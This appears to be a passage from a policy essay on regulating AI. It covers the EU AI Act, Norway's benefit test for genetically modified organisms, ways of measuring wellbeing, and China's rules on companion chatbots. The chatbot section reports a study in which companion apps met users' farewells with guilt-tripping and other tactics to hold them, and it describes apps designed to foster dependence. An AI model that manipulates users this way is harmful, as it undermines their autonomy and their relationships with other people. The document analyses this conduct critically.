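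The high-risk list, Annex III, covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI that serves as a safety part in products such as medical devices is also high-risk if EU law already requires an outside body to check the product.

Only new legislation can change the bans. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself, but only if they fall within the eight areas and are at least as dangerous as the uses already listed. The European Commission's first annual review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), covers 3,791 incidents that an OECD database had collected between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the act or under other EU laws, such as data protection. About 30 percent were close enough to the two lists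 to need a detailed look.

The review found a potential gap for software that makes sexual images of real people, which the ninth ban now addresses. It also found that most self-help therapy chatbots fit none of the high-risk uses, and the Commission decided to monitor them. The database draws mostly on news coverage, so it is a poor guide to harms that never reach the news. For example, applicants rejected by a biased program often won't know that a program was involved.

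### What providers and deployers must do

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them to an acceptable level. It must use training data that are relevant and reasonably representative, and check them for bias. It must also write technical documentation and design the system to keep logs automatically and let a person override or stop it. The provider then assesses whether the system meets these requirements, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

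Deployers have lighter duties than providers. They must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months, and stop using the system if they find a serious risk. Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. Public bodies, lenders that score borrowers, and insurers that price life or health policies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

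Fines for a prohibited practice can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content is lower, at €15 million or 3 percent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and the same ceiling applies to breaches of the high-risk duties. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each country decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities, so a police force that broke the rules might not be fined.

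### How intended purpose does the sorting

A provider largely decides which rules apply to its product, because regulators determine a system's intended purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Software advertised for ranking job candidates is high-risk, but the same software advertised for scheduling interviews probably is not.

A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgment and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles individuals, which limits the exemption's use in hiring and lending.

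This gives companies a reason to describe their products modestly. Providers of high-risk systems must plan for foreseeable misuse, but such misuse does not by itself make a system high-risk. The ban on fake intimate images, by contrast, also covers a provider that never intended its system to make them, if the system foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards.

The approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose systems. Suppose a recruiter at a medium-sized company asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank 200 job applications, though its provider never offered it as a hiring tool. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on all the duties of a provider. The company would then have to document and assess a system it did not build, without having seen the training data.

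The chatbot's original provider must normally hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly forbidden turning the product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service may be enough. The responsibility then rests with a company that has little ability to meet it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint about the Texas bill, that use rules can burden ordinary businesses with paperwork about someone else's technology, applies here too. The act also does not specify how much a deployer must do to change a purpose, so it is unclear whether a recruiter who only types a request has changed it. Even if the recruiter has, a regulator would rarely notice the change, because the request looks like any other office use of a chatbot.

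### Emotion recognition

A call center could use a program that estimates from a person's voice whether they are angry. It would break the sixth ban if it used the program on its employees. It could use the program on customers who phone in, but the system would be high-risk and the call center would have to tell them about it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, make the same distinction between a call center's employees and its customers.

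Both voices are usually on the same recording, so a lawful system must ignore one of them. *EU AI Act Shock*, an article in the trade publication UC Today, warns businesses to be wary of any vendor that cannot explain in writing whether its product infers emotions from biometric data.

The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Software that detects anger in the words of an employee's emails therefore does not count, though it may still be high-risk as a tool for monitoring workers. A camera that detects a truck driver falling asleep is also outside the ban, because the act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion.

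The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. Safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot cite theft as a reason to use emotion-recognition software on its cashiers. General monitoring for stress or burnout is not allowed either, even if the employer means well. A company may use the software in training exercises, as long as the results never reach the people who decide on pay and promotion.

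The act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The science is weak, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students are in a poor position to refuse. But the science is no better when the systems are used on customers, and an asylum seeker at a border has even less power to refuse than an employee. In the consultation for the 2026 review, several respondents asked to extend the ban to migration. The European Commission saw no immediate need, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would fail to protect people, but nobody could have had such evidence because those rules had not started to apply.

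A high-risk label does not make a use legal under other laws. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints, well over half a million euros, for analyzing customers' emotions in recorded calls.

### Face recognition by the police

Live face recognition compares the faces of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. It could help find a kidnapped child, but it also lets a government see who attends a protest. The act bans police from using it in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life. The third is to find a suspect in a serious crime that is on a set list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

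Each country must first pass a law permitting such uses, and may choose stricter rules. A court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, and the use must be limited in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop and delete all the data and results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based on the system's output alone.

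So for the police the ban works more like a licensing system, and governments have begun to use it. In July 2026 a German parliamentary committee approved a bill that would allow the federal police to use real-time AI surveillance, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The Greens and the Left opposed it. That month, Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) covered a dispute in Italy over face recognition under the act. McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (2026) reported the Italian system's deployment on October 1, while the EU's fundamental rights agency was monitoring concerns about privacy and surveillance.

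The ban does not cover searches through recorded video after an event, but these are high-risk, so police will need to follow the high-risk rules once those apply. In 2025, Hungary's parliament passed laws that effectively outlawed Pride marches and allowed face recognition against people who attended. A Commission spokesperson, asked if this was legal, said it depended on whether the police used real-time or retrospective software, as Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped write the act, considered the plan clearly prohibited. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three rights groups called for legal proceedings against Hungary.

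The definition of "real-time" includes short delays so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes. But someone who avoids a march for fear of being identified loses the same freedom whether police check the video that afternoon or the following week. The distinction between real-time and later identification does more to protect people from being stopped on the spot than from being recorded and traced.

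The act also leaves a broader gap by exempting AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, even when a private contractor operates them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so lawmakers had limited power to regulate these uses. Still, the exemption covers some of the uses that add most to state power, including military targeting and intelligence work. It also gives governments an incentive to classify surveillance programs as national security instead of policing.

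The act requires annual public reports on live face recognition. Their template must include how many requests the authorities decided and the results. It doesn't have to include how many missing people or suspects the police found, so the reports could show how often governments use this power but not whether it makes anyone safer.

### The 2026 delay

The duties for the uses in Annex III were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that, an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. Its preamble explains that technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission also missed its February 2, 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and was still preparing them in May.

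The European Parliament approved the amendment on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). Member state governments approved it in the Council on June 29. It took effect on July 27 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Duties for Annex III uses now begin in December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and duties for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028, a year later than planned. Most of the safeguards on retrospective face recognition are also delayed, because it is a high-risk use.

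The lawmakers also made some lasting changes, narrowing the definition of a safety component and weakening the duty to train staff. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that machinery will fall under its own safety law rather than directly under the AI Act.

Other parts of the act went ahead. The first eight bans stayed in force, and the ninth took effect on December 2, 2026. Disclosure duties began on August 2, though providers of older systems had until December 2 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. The Commission gained powers to investigate and fine the developers of general-purpose models on August 2, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

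The changes disappointed critics who consider the act too burdensome. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls them "more cosmetic than real" because they keep most of what Raposo sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. Civil rights groups objected that the changes went too far. When the Commission proposed them in November 2025 as part of a wider package of changes to digital law, European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organizations condemned the package as a rollback of fundamental rights.

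The effects of the delay may last well beyond the new dates. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. Vendors of hiring software therefore have 16 more months to sell products that may never have to meet the requirements. Even if the duties are too heavy, as Raposo argues, postponing them does not make them lighter, and it leaves applicants and borrowers without the protection in the meantime.

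### Enforcement so far

The bans have been in force since February 2025, but for most of that time few authorities could enforce them. The rules on fines began to apply in August 2025, and the main enforcement powers a year later. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under them and that responsibility was scattered among many national bodies. In May 2026, the European Commission cited a lack of practical experience as a reason for leaving most of the list unchanged.

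Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the rules' first enforcement test, in October 2026, which concerned incidents at AI labs and not a banned use. The bans may still be working despite the shortage of cases, because a company may quietly withdraw a product to avoid a fine of 7 percent of its turnover. But such withdrawals are hard to count, and they are weak evidence of what governments will do.

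### Safe, but worth having?

The act requires a company to show that its high-risk system is acceptably safe, but not that the system makes anyone better off. Suppose a hiring program is accurate and unbiased, and a trained manager supervises it. Employers can now screen thousands of applications cheaply, so people apply for many more jobs, are no more likely to get one, and spend their evenings recording video answers for software to grade. The program saves employers money and violates nobody's rights, but it makes looking for work more miserable.

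The lawmakers gave some weight to benefits. Providers must test whether a high-risk system performs consistently for its intended purpose, so a hiring program that cannot identify good candidates should fail. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must weigh the likely benefit to individuals and society as one of eleven criteria. A large benefit may spare a use from extra duties, but having no benefit is not grounds for keeping it off the market. A stated purpose of the act, in its first article, is to promote the uptake of AI, which assumes that more use of trustworthy AI is generally good.

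Liberals can reasonably reply that the state should not judge whether a legal product is worth having. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. People disagree about what makes a life go well, and many enjoy things that a ministry would consider worthless. Officials are also bad at predicting which inventions will be useful, and a government that could ban AI uses for lacking social value might start with uses it finds politically inconvenient.

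This reply is convincing when adults choose an AI system for themselves, but less so for most of the high-risk list, where one party chooses the system and another has to live with the result. An employer's purchase of hiring software shows that the employer expects to gain from it, not that applicants will, and applicants often cannot avoid it. The act takes account of this problem by requiring the Commission to consider whether people can opt out and whether they are in a weaker position than the deployer.

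The act already requires the police to show more than that a system is safe. Before approving live face recognition, a judge must find it necessary for a specific purpose and consider how much harm would follow without it. This fits the liberal view that people with power over others should have to justify using it. Employers, landlords and banks have less power than the police, but enough to do someone serious harm. A liberal could consistently ask them to show some benefit to the people they screen, while applying only the ordinary harm test to a chatbot that a person chose freely.

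Governments do sometimes consider a product's benefits. The EU refuses to approve a medicine that is safe but does not work, and Norway considers benefit to society when it decides on genetically modified organisms. But the patient who takes the risk of a medicine is also the one it is meant to help, and a trial can measure whether it does. Regulators would find it much harder to agree on what a hiring program should do for the people it rejects.

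## Norway's legal test of benefit to society

Since 1993, Norwegian law has required officials to consider whether releasing a genetically modified organism (GMO) would benefit society. GMOs are plants, animals or microbes whose genes have been altered in a laboratory. Most countries that regulate them consider only whether they are safe for people and the environment. In the Ministry of Climate and Environment's translation, section 10 of the *Gene Technology Act* (1993) allows the release of a GMO, which includes growing, importing or selling it, only if there is no risk of harm to health or the environment. Officials must also give "considerable weight" to whether the release will be "of benefit to society and is likely to promote sustainable development." Section 1 also requires the use of GMOs to be ethically justifiable.

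The wording leaves open how much benefit is enough. Many of those involved thought it required a new product to be better than existing ones. Myskja and Myhr (2020) report in *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* that the environment ministry rejected this reading, but they think the wording could support either view. As long as much of the public opposes the technology, officials might see no reason to admit a product that is no better than those already sold, or they might let consumers choose among safe products, as in other markets.

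### From a phrase to a checklist

The Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board, an independent body appointed by the government, had the job of deciding what "benefit to society" meant in practice. Its *Sustainability, benefit to the community and ethics* (2003), first published in Norwegian in 2000, took its approach from the approval of new antibiotics. Norway's medicines regulator checks that an antibiotic works and has acceptable side effects. It also considers what problem the drug would solve, what the alternatives are, and what would happen if bacteria became resistant to it. A drug can leave other people worse off even when its maker wants to sell it and a patient wants to buy it.

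The Board turned this into a list of questions about a GMO:

- Does anyone need it, judging by demand or in some other way?
- Would it help to solve a problem that society has?
- Is it much better than similar products already on sale?
- Are there better ways to solve the same problem?
- Would it create jobs, especially in rural areas?
- Would it harm existing producers that are worth preserving?

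The Board weighs the answers together instead of adding them up to a score, and some questions will not matter in a given case. "Society" means mainly Norway, today and in the near future, because the Board considers global and long-term effects under sustainable development. In 2005 the government put parts of the Board's guidance into the regulations on impact assessment.

The legal scholar Apolline Roger considers the question of need the most original part of the test (*In the Public Interest*). An ordinary assessment of a new quarry would compare the jobs it creates with the noise, pollution and loss of tourists. Norway's approach would also require checking whether existing quarries or recycled stone could supply the same material. For hiring software, the equivalent question would be whether an employer could choose candidates equally well with a shorter application form.

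### Five carnations and a maize

In June 2017 the government finished a group of cases that show how the test works. It raised no objection to five carnations with altered petal colors, but banned a maize called 1507 and three types of oilseed rape, as the Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Amendment to the regulations relating to a prohibition* (2017) explains. The EU had already authorized all of these products, and such products are legal in Norway unless the government prohibits them.

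The producer of some of the carnations is the only applicant that has answered the Board's questions about benefit and sustainability. It argued that the flowers gave buyers new colors, added to biological knowledge, and brought local jobs and better wages. The Board judged the extra benefit negligible, because any successful flower business creates jobs and the market already offered carnations in many colors. But a majority recommended approval because a ban seemed excessive for such an unimportant product. Some members later accepted the criticism that the decision was inconsistent and said they should have voted no.

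Maize 1507 produces a toxin that kills certain insects and can survive spraying with the weedkiller glufosinate ammonium. The application covered only imports, for animal feed and industrial use. Norway's scientific committee for food safety found the plant essentially identical to ordinary maize apart from the added traits, and the Norwegian Environment Agency advised the government to allow it. But 15 of the Board's 19 members wanted a ban. They saw no benefit to Norway, and objected that Norway prohibits glufosinate ammonium as a danger to health and the environment. Importing a crop designed for use with the weedkiller, they argued, would mean accepting risks for foreign farm workers that Norway considers too great for its own.

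The government agreed with the Board. Critics could reply that Norway imports many conventional crops grown with pesticides it does not allow. Myskja and Myhr see a moral difference because maize 1507 was specifically intended for use with such a pesticide, but that difference means little to farm workers, who breathe in the pesticide either way.

The Board's latest statement on the law, *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (Bioteknologirådet, 2026), identifies maize 1507 as the only product that Norway has banned without relying on a risk to health or the environment. The government gave an ethical reason for that ban. So a lack of benefit alone has never kept a product out of Norway, and Norway allowed the carnations in even though the Board saw no significant benefit in them.

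### One maize, two uses

Usefulness was more directly at issue in the case of another maize, MON810. It produces a toxin against the European corn borer, a moth whose larvae damage maize, and the EU authorized it in 1998. MON810 is the only GMO that European farmers grow commercially, mostly in Spain. But the Board pointed out in an opinion that the moth is barely found in Norway, according to Amelie Riedesel's undergraduate case study, *Responsible Innovation in GMO Governance*.

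In February 2013 the Board concluded that growing a plant whose insecticide served no purpose and might harm the environment would be a loss to society. The Norwegian Environment Agency (Miljødirektoratet) reached a similar conclusion about farming in *Genmodifisert mais MON810* (2015). It cited the uselessness of the trait in Norway, uncertainty about the effect on other insects, the cost of keeping the crop separate from ordinary maize, and ethical doubts among part of the public. However, it advised the government to allow imports for processing and animal feed, which the Board had recommended refusing, because it found no sufficient reason to ban them.

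The agency's advice was a simple form of use-based regulation, since it gave a different answer for each use of the same plant. The case also shows that benefit can depend on place. A trait that protects a harvest in Spain does nothing for a Norwegian farmer, so no laboratory could have measured the plant's benefit once for all of Europe. The government never decided the case. It left MON810 out of its final assessments in 2017 because the relevant EU authorization had expired by then.

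### Few products, and several reasons

The only products now legal on the Norwegian market under the Gene Technology Act are six genetically modified carnations. The government has also allowed a vaccine for arctic foxes and some trials of medicines. By comparison, the EU had authorized 89 genetically modified products for food and feed by February 2026.

In *A Forward-Looking Regulatory Framework for GMO* (2018), the Norwegian Biotechnology Advisory Board gave two reasons for the difference other than the benefit test: few applications had met the law's requirements, and Norwegian producers and consumers had shown very little demand. The history of fish feed, where processed products do not have to pass the benefit test, supports the point about demand. For years, four feed companies had an exemption that let them use processed material from 19 genetically modified plants. They never used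 it because they feared that customers would stop buying Norwegian salmon, and the food safety authority ended the exemption in 2014.

By 2020 Norway had banned ten genetically modified plants that the EU had authorized. Myskja and Myhr list a lack of social benefit among the reasons for all ten bans, but the main reason for nine of them was a risk, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance genes. Europe's experience also suggests that GMOs can be kept out without a benefit test, since the EU has none and its farmers grow only one genetically modified crop.

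The test may still have discouraged companies from applying, but nobody can count the applications they never sent. Bioteknologirådet thinks Norway's separate procedures and extra requirements probably made the country less attractive, though it cannot distinguish their effect from that of weak demand.

In practice, the Board also rarely got the information it needed, because most applicants left its questions unanswered. Norway is a small market, so companies had little reason to spend money on answers that only Norway wanted. Answering might also have seemed to concede that regulators were entitled to ask, which could have encouraged larger countries to do the same. The Board has no budget for its own studies. Applicants complained that the questions were too general and hard to answer with evidence.

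### Why support for the test weakened

In 2018 all of the Board's members wanted to keep benefit, sustainability and ethics in the law, but they disagreed about what to require of a product. Seven wanted to give considerable weight to a positive contribution, as a way to steer the technology. Six thought that having no bad effects should be enough for minor genetic changes, and one thought it should be enough for every GMO.

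The Norwegian Public Committee on Gene Technology then reviewed the whole law in *Gene technology in a sustainable future* (2023), known in Norway as NOU 2023:18. The committee split seven to four. The majority believed that the existing rules blocked useful products, and proposed lighter requirements for plants and animals with genetic changes that conventional breeding could have produced. The minority wanted to update the current system but keep its main features. Both groups supported some test of benefit, and proposed a single judgment of whether a product is ethically justifiable, based on its usefulness, its sustainability, a fair distribution of its effects, and transparency.

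Parliament narrowed the test in 2025, mainly to encourage research and innovation, according to Stortinget's committee report *Innstilling fra energi- og miljøkomiteen om Endringer i genteknologiloven*. The amendments in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 63* (2025) let officials approve a field trial without considering benefit, sustainability or ethics, and bar them from considering these factors for trials of human medicines. In March 2026 the Environment Agency approved a field trial of a blight-resistant potato, the first GMO field trial Norway had approved since the law was passed 33 years earlier.

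By June 2026, 10 of the Board's 15 members wanted to abolish the test. Three of the ten had sat on the 2023 committee, which had unanimously supported it. The majority's best argument is that the test works in only one direction. Norway can ban a product that the EU allows, but in practice it cannot admit one that the EU forbids, however useful it might be. A very good result on the test therefore adds almost nothing to an application, while a bad one can lead to its rejection. Officials have never used the test in a product's favor. The majority also complained that the Board found the criteria hard to apply consistently.

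The five members in the minority replied that the test lets a democracy judge technology on more than risk, and that it protects consumer trust. They also mentioned Norway's vulnerable ecosystems and small farms. They saw no reason for Norway to give up any right it has to refuse products it does not want.

The test may soon apply to fewer gene-edited plants. ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture* (2026) describes new EU rules that treat gene-edited plants much like conventional crops if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. The Board expects Norway to exempt such plants too.

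### The hormone that only raised output

The European Union once came close to adopting its own benefit test. Bovine somatotropin (BST) is a hormone that cows produce. In the 1980s Monsanto and other companies learned to make it with genetically modified bacteria. Farmers who inject cows with BST get more milk from each one, but the hormone doesn't treat any disease. American regulators approved Monsanto's version in 1993. Europe already had more milk than it could sell, and had limited production with quotas since 1984.

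European law judged veterinary medicines on quality, safety and efficacy. Opponents of BST proposed a fourth criterion, social and economic effects. This would have let a regulator refuse a safe and effective drug because, for example, it would put small dairy farms out of business. Industry called the new criterion the "fourth hurdle" and objected that nobody could predict how officials would apply it. The European Commission declined to make it a general condition of approval, but reserved the right to depart from scientific advice for wider policy reasons. From 1990, European governments kept BST off the market with a series of temporary bans.

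EU ministers made the ban permanent in December 1999 on animal welfare grounds. A scientific committee had reported that March that the hormone BST increased the risk of foot disorders and of mastitis, a painful infection of the udder. The ministers noted that farmers used BST only to raise milk production. EU law already restricted giving farm animals substances for nonmedical purposes without evidence that this would not harm them.

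Animal welfare was probably also easier to defend abroad than health or the protection of small farms. World trade rules that took effect in 1995 require governments to support many health restrictions with scientific evidence, and in 1998 the EU lost a case over its ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. A ban to protect small farms would have looked like protectionism.

The lack of benefit still influenced the result. A vet will accept painful side effects from a treatment that saves a cow's life, but when the only gain is more milk in a market with a surplus, a moderate harm is enough to justify a ban. The Norwegian government had reasoned the same way when it proposed the Gene Technology Act, writing that the purpose of a release should matter more as the risk increases. This is a weaker benefit test than the one in section 10, and easier to apply, because officials need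 to consider benefits only after someone has shown a harm.

### Three accounts of a good life

More milk, jobs, cheaper software and most other items on an official list of benefits are good only if they benefit someone, so a benefit test eventually needs an account of wellbeing. Philosophers usually distinguish three such accounts, following a classification in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

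On the first account, a life goes better the more good experiences it contains, such as pleasure and contentment, and the fewer bad ones. On the second, it goes well when people get what they want, even if they never feel any different. Many economists rely on a version of this when they treat people's purchases as evidence of what is good for them. On the third, some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include friendship, knowledge, health and achievement. The related capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum is concerned with what people are actually able to do and be, such as taking part in politics, and whether they do it is up to them.

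The three can disagree about the same product. For example, an app might answer a user's messages from friends. It imitates the user's style, remembers birthdays and writes a kind note when a friend's father dies. At first the user checks each message, but after a few months the app sends them unchecked, and the friends never find out.

If only experience matters, the app looks good, because the user has less to worry about and the friends enjoy more attentive messages. If wellbeing depends on satisfied preferences, the result is mixed. The user gets the free time they want, but may also want to be a loyal friend. The friends almost certainly want to hear from a person, and that preference goes unsatisfied even though they don't know it. If wellbeing consists of a list of goods that includes friendship, the app does serious damage, because the user no longer takes part in the friendship.

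Each account also has a familiar weakness. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked while they floated in a tank, and most people who hear of it feel that a life inside would lack something. Preferences can come from advertising, addiction or low expectations. A government that writes a list may leave out what some of its citizens value most.

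### Putting a number on satisfaction

The British government can compare gains and losses without first settling that argument. Surveys ask people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is a one-point change on that scale for one person for one year. Two people who each gain half a point for a year also gain one WELLBY between them.

Suppose the messaging app has 100,000 users and lowers their life satisfaction by an average of 0.05 points for a year. The loss is 0.05 × 100,000 × 1, or 5,000 WELLBYs. The UK Treasury's guidance values each at £13,000 in 2019 prices, which makes the loss worth £65 million, or £650 per user. The guidance also gives a range of £10,000 to £16,000 per WELLBY, so the loss could be from £50 million to £80 million. The £10,000 figure comes from the government's value for a year of healthy life, and the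 £16,000 figure from research on how income affects satisfaction. Analysts adjust these values for inflation and income growth, so the total in today's money would be higher.

The calculation is simple, but the 0.05 is hard to obtain. If people's answers to the survey question vary with a standard deviation of about two points, a randomized trial would need roughly 25,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting so small an effect. Measuring the same people before and after would reduce that number. Researchers have begun to run trials of chatbots and wellbeing, but few companies would pay for one this large unless the law required it.

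An average also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. The total would be the same if 5,000 users each lost a full point and the other 95,000 noticed no difference, though most people would consider that much worse. The total also leaves out the friends, unless somebody surveys them. Because people rate their lives as a whole, their answers already include the value they get from the app's convenience, so an analyst who subtracted that convenience from the £65 million would count it twice.

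A measure like this would have given Norway's Board a common unit for some of its questions. In 2018 the Board recommended methods from cost-benefit analysis, while accepting that some important benefits have no obvious price. But life satisfaction does not settle the dispute among the three accounts. It is based on people's own judgment of their lives, so it would not reflect the harm to the friendship if neither the user nor the friends ever felt it.

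### Calls for a wellbeing test for AI

Several organizations now want governments to judge AI by what it does for people. Carnegie UK, a foundation that works on wellbeing policy, argues for this in *Governing AI for Collective Wellbeing* (2026), which uses "collective wellbeing" to mean social, economic, environmental and democratic wellbeing together. By that standard, a service could please all its users and still do badly if it weakened local democracy.

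The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, wants governments to decide which problems AI should help solve and to steer its development toward them, including in the workplace. This is close to the view of the seven members of Norway's Board who hoped in 2018 that a benefit test would guide technology in a good direction.

Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical applies Catholic social teaching to AI, judging economic and technical change by whether it serves human dignity and the common good. The Pro-Human AI Declaration also holds that AI should serve people, and especially emphasizes keeping humans in control.

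These proposals are closer to the list account than to the other two, so they could conflict with the Treasury's measure. In Catholic teaching, for example, work is a good in itself as well as a source of income. If people who lost their jobs to AI received generous payments and were just as satisfied a year later, a WELLBY calculation would show no loss, although under Catholic teaching they would still have lost something good.

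Norway applies its test to permission to sell, which is the most demanding way to use one. A government could instead apply such a test only to its own spending, and refuse to buy or subsidize an AI system without evidence that it helps patients, pupils or claimants. Private buyers could still make their own choice. The Treasury designed its guidance for spending decisions of this kind.

### Objections and replies

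Norway's experience partly answers the liberal objection that a benefit test is paternalistic. The Board's guidance concentrates on effects on third parties, and the Board allowed the carnations because banning a harmless flower seemed excessive. Limiting the test to systems that one party imposes on another, such as hiring software, would avoid most of the remaining paternalism. The messaging app is harder to classify, because the user chose it but the user's friends never agreed to it.

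Benefits are also hard to foresee. The Board's guidance mainly covers the present and the near future, which puts a product at a disadvantage if people discover its best uses later. This problem is greater for a general-purpose model, because its developer cannot list its uses in advance. The usual response is to leave research free and make early decisions provisional. Norway moved in this direction in 2025, when parliament exempted field trials and allowed conditional approval for products that meet an especially great need. Such a product can be approved on somewhat less evidence about safety if the company supplies the missing data later. Officials can also approve a GMO for a limited period. A government could likewise permit an AI use for two years and renew the permission if the evidence was good.

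A benefit test would work only for a small number of uses, because no agency could examine every AI app. Norway's Board struggled to get evidence about even a few dozen plants. The test would have to concentrate on uses that affect many people who cannot refuse, such as those on the EU's high-risk list, for which providers must already prepare safety documents.

Norway's record best supports the objection that the test is open to political capture. The Board asks, among other things, whether a product would harm existing producers worth preserving, which gives those producers a legal argument against a competitor. Organizations of farmers and agricultural cooperatives were among those asking for the ban on maize 1507. Taxi companies, publishers and professional associations could use a similar question to resist AI, even if it served the public well.

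Norway limits the danger by holding public consultations and publishing the Board's opinions, with the names of the members on each side. Trade law also forbids disguised protectionism. These safeguards make favoritism easier to see, but they don't stop a parliament that wants to protect an industry. A better safeguard would be for officials to count the harm to people who lose their livelihoods, as they would if they were measuring wellbeing, without treating the survival of a particular business as a benefit in itself.

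## Companion chatbots in China, California and New York

Since July 15, 2026, companies in China may not offer a companion chatbot that makes users so dependent on it that their relationships with other people suffer. Most technology law does not regulate people's friendships. California and New York also regulate companion chatbots, but their laws are narrower and deal mainly with suicide and with users who forget that they are talking to a machine.

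Unlike Norway's law on genetically modified organisms, which requires a company to show that its product does some good, these laws test only for harm. But officials can't decide that someone depends too much on a chatbot without some idea of what a good life includes, and China's measures assume that it includes other people.

### China's ban on designing for dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with four other agencies in April 2026. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication and that offer the public "sustained emotional interaction," as translated in Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists customer service, question answering,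 work assistants, education and scientific research as exempt, but only if they do not involve ongoing emotional interaction.

The most unusual rule bans providers from having certain goals for the service, namely replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or inducing addiction. A separate article bans flattering or indulging users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, as well as manipulating them into decisions against their own interests. A regulator would probably have to examine design documents and performance targets to determine a company's goals. A firm that rewarded its engineers for making conversations longer might be found in violation before anyone could identify a harmed user.

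The provider must also tell users that they are talking to AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have been talking. The full text, as translated by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), applies the two-hour reminder to everyone, though some English summaries limit it to users who seem addicted. If users show signs of dependence, the provider must add a prominent notice, such as a pop-up, that AI generated what they are reading.

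When a user asks to leave, the service must stop at once and may not keep talking to hold them back. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells to popular companion apps. The apps answered more than a third of them with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something.

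If a user is extremely distressed, the chatbot must respond with calming messages and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Singer and Sheehan (2026) explain in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the December 2025 draft would also have required a human employee to take over the conversation. They cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse.

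The regulators dropped that requirement and a ban on imitating an elderly user's relatives. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (aisafetychina, 2026) found that the final version generally made compliance easier for companies but tightened the protection of children. Nobody may offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the measures cover. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

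The measures also bar companion chatbots from generating content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism," the Communist Party's term for accounts of its history that it rejects. So when a user confides doubts about the government, the company must keep the chatbot's replies within the official line.

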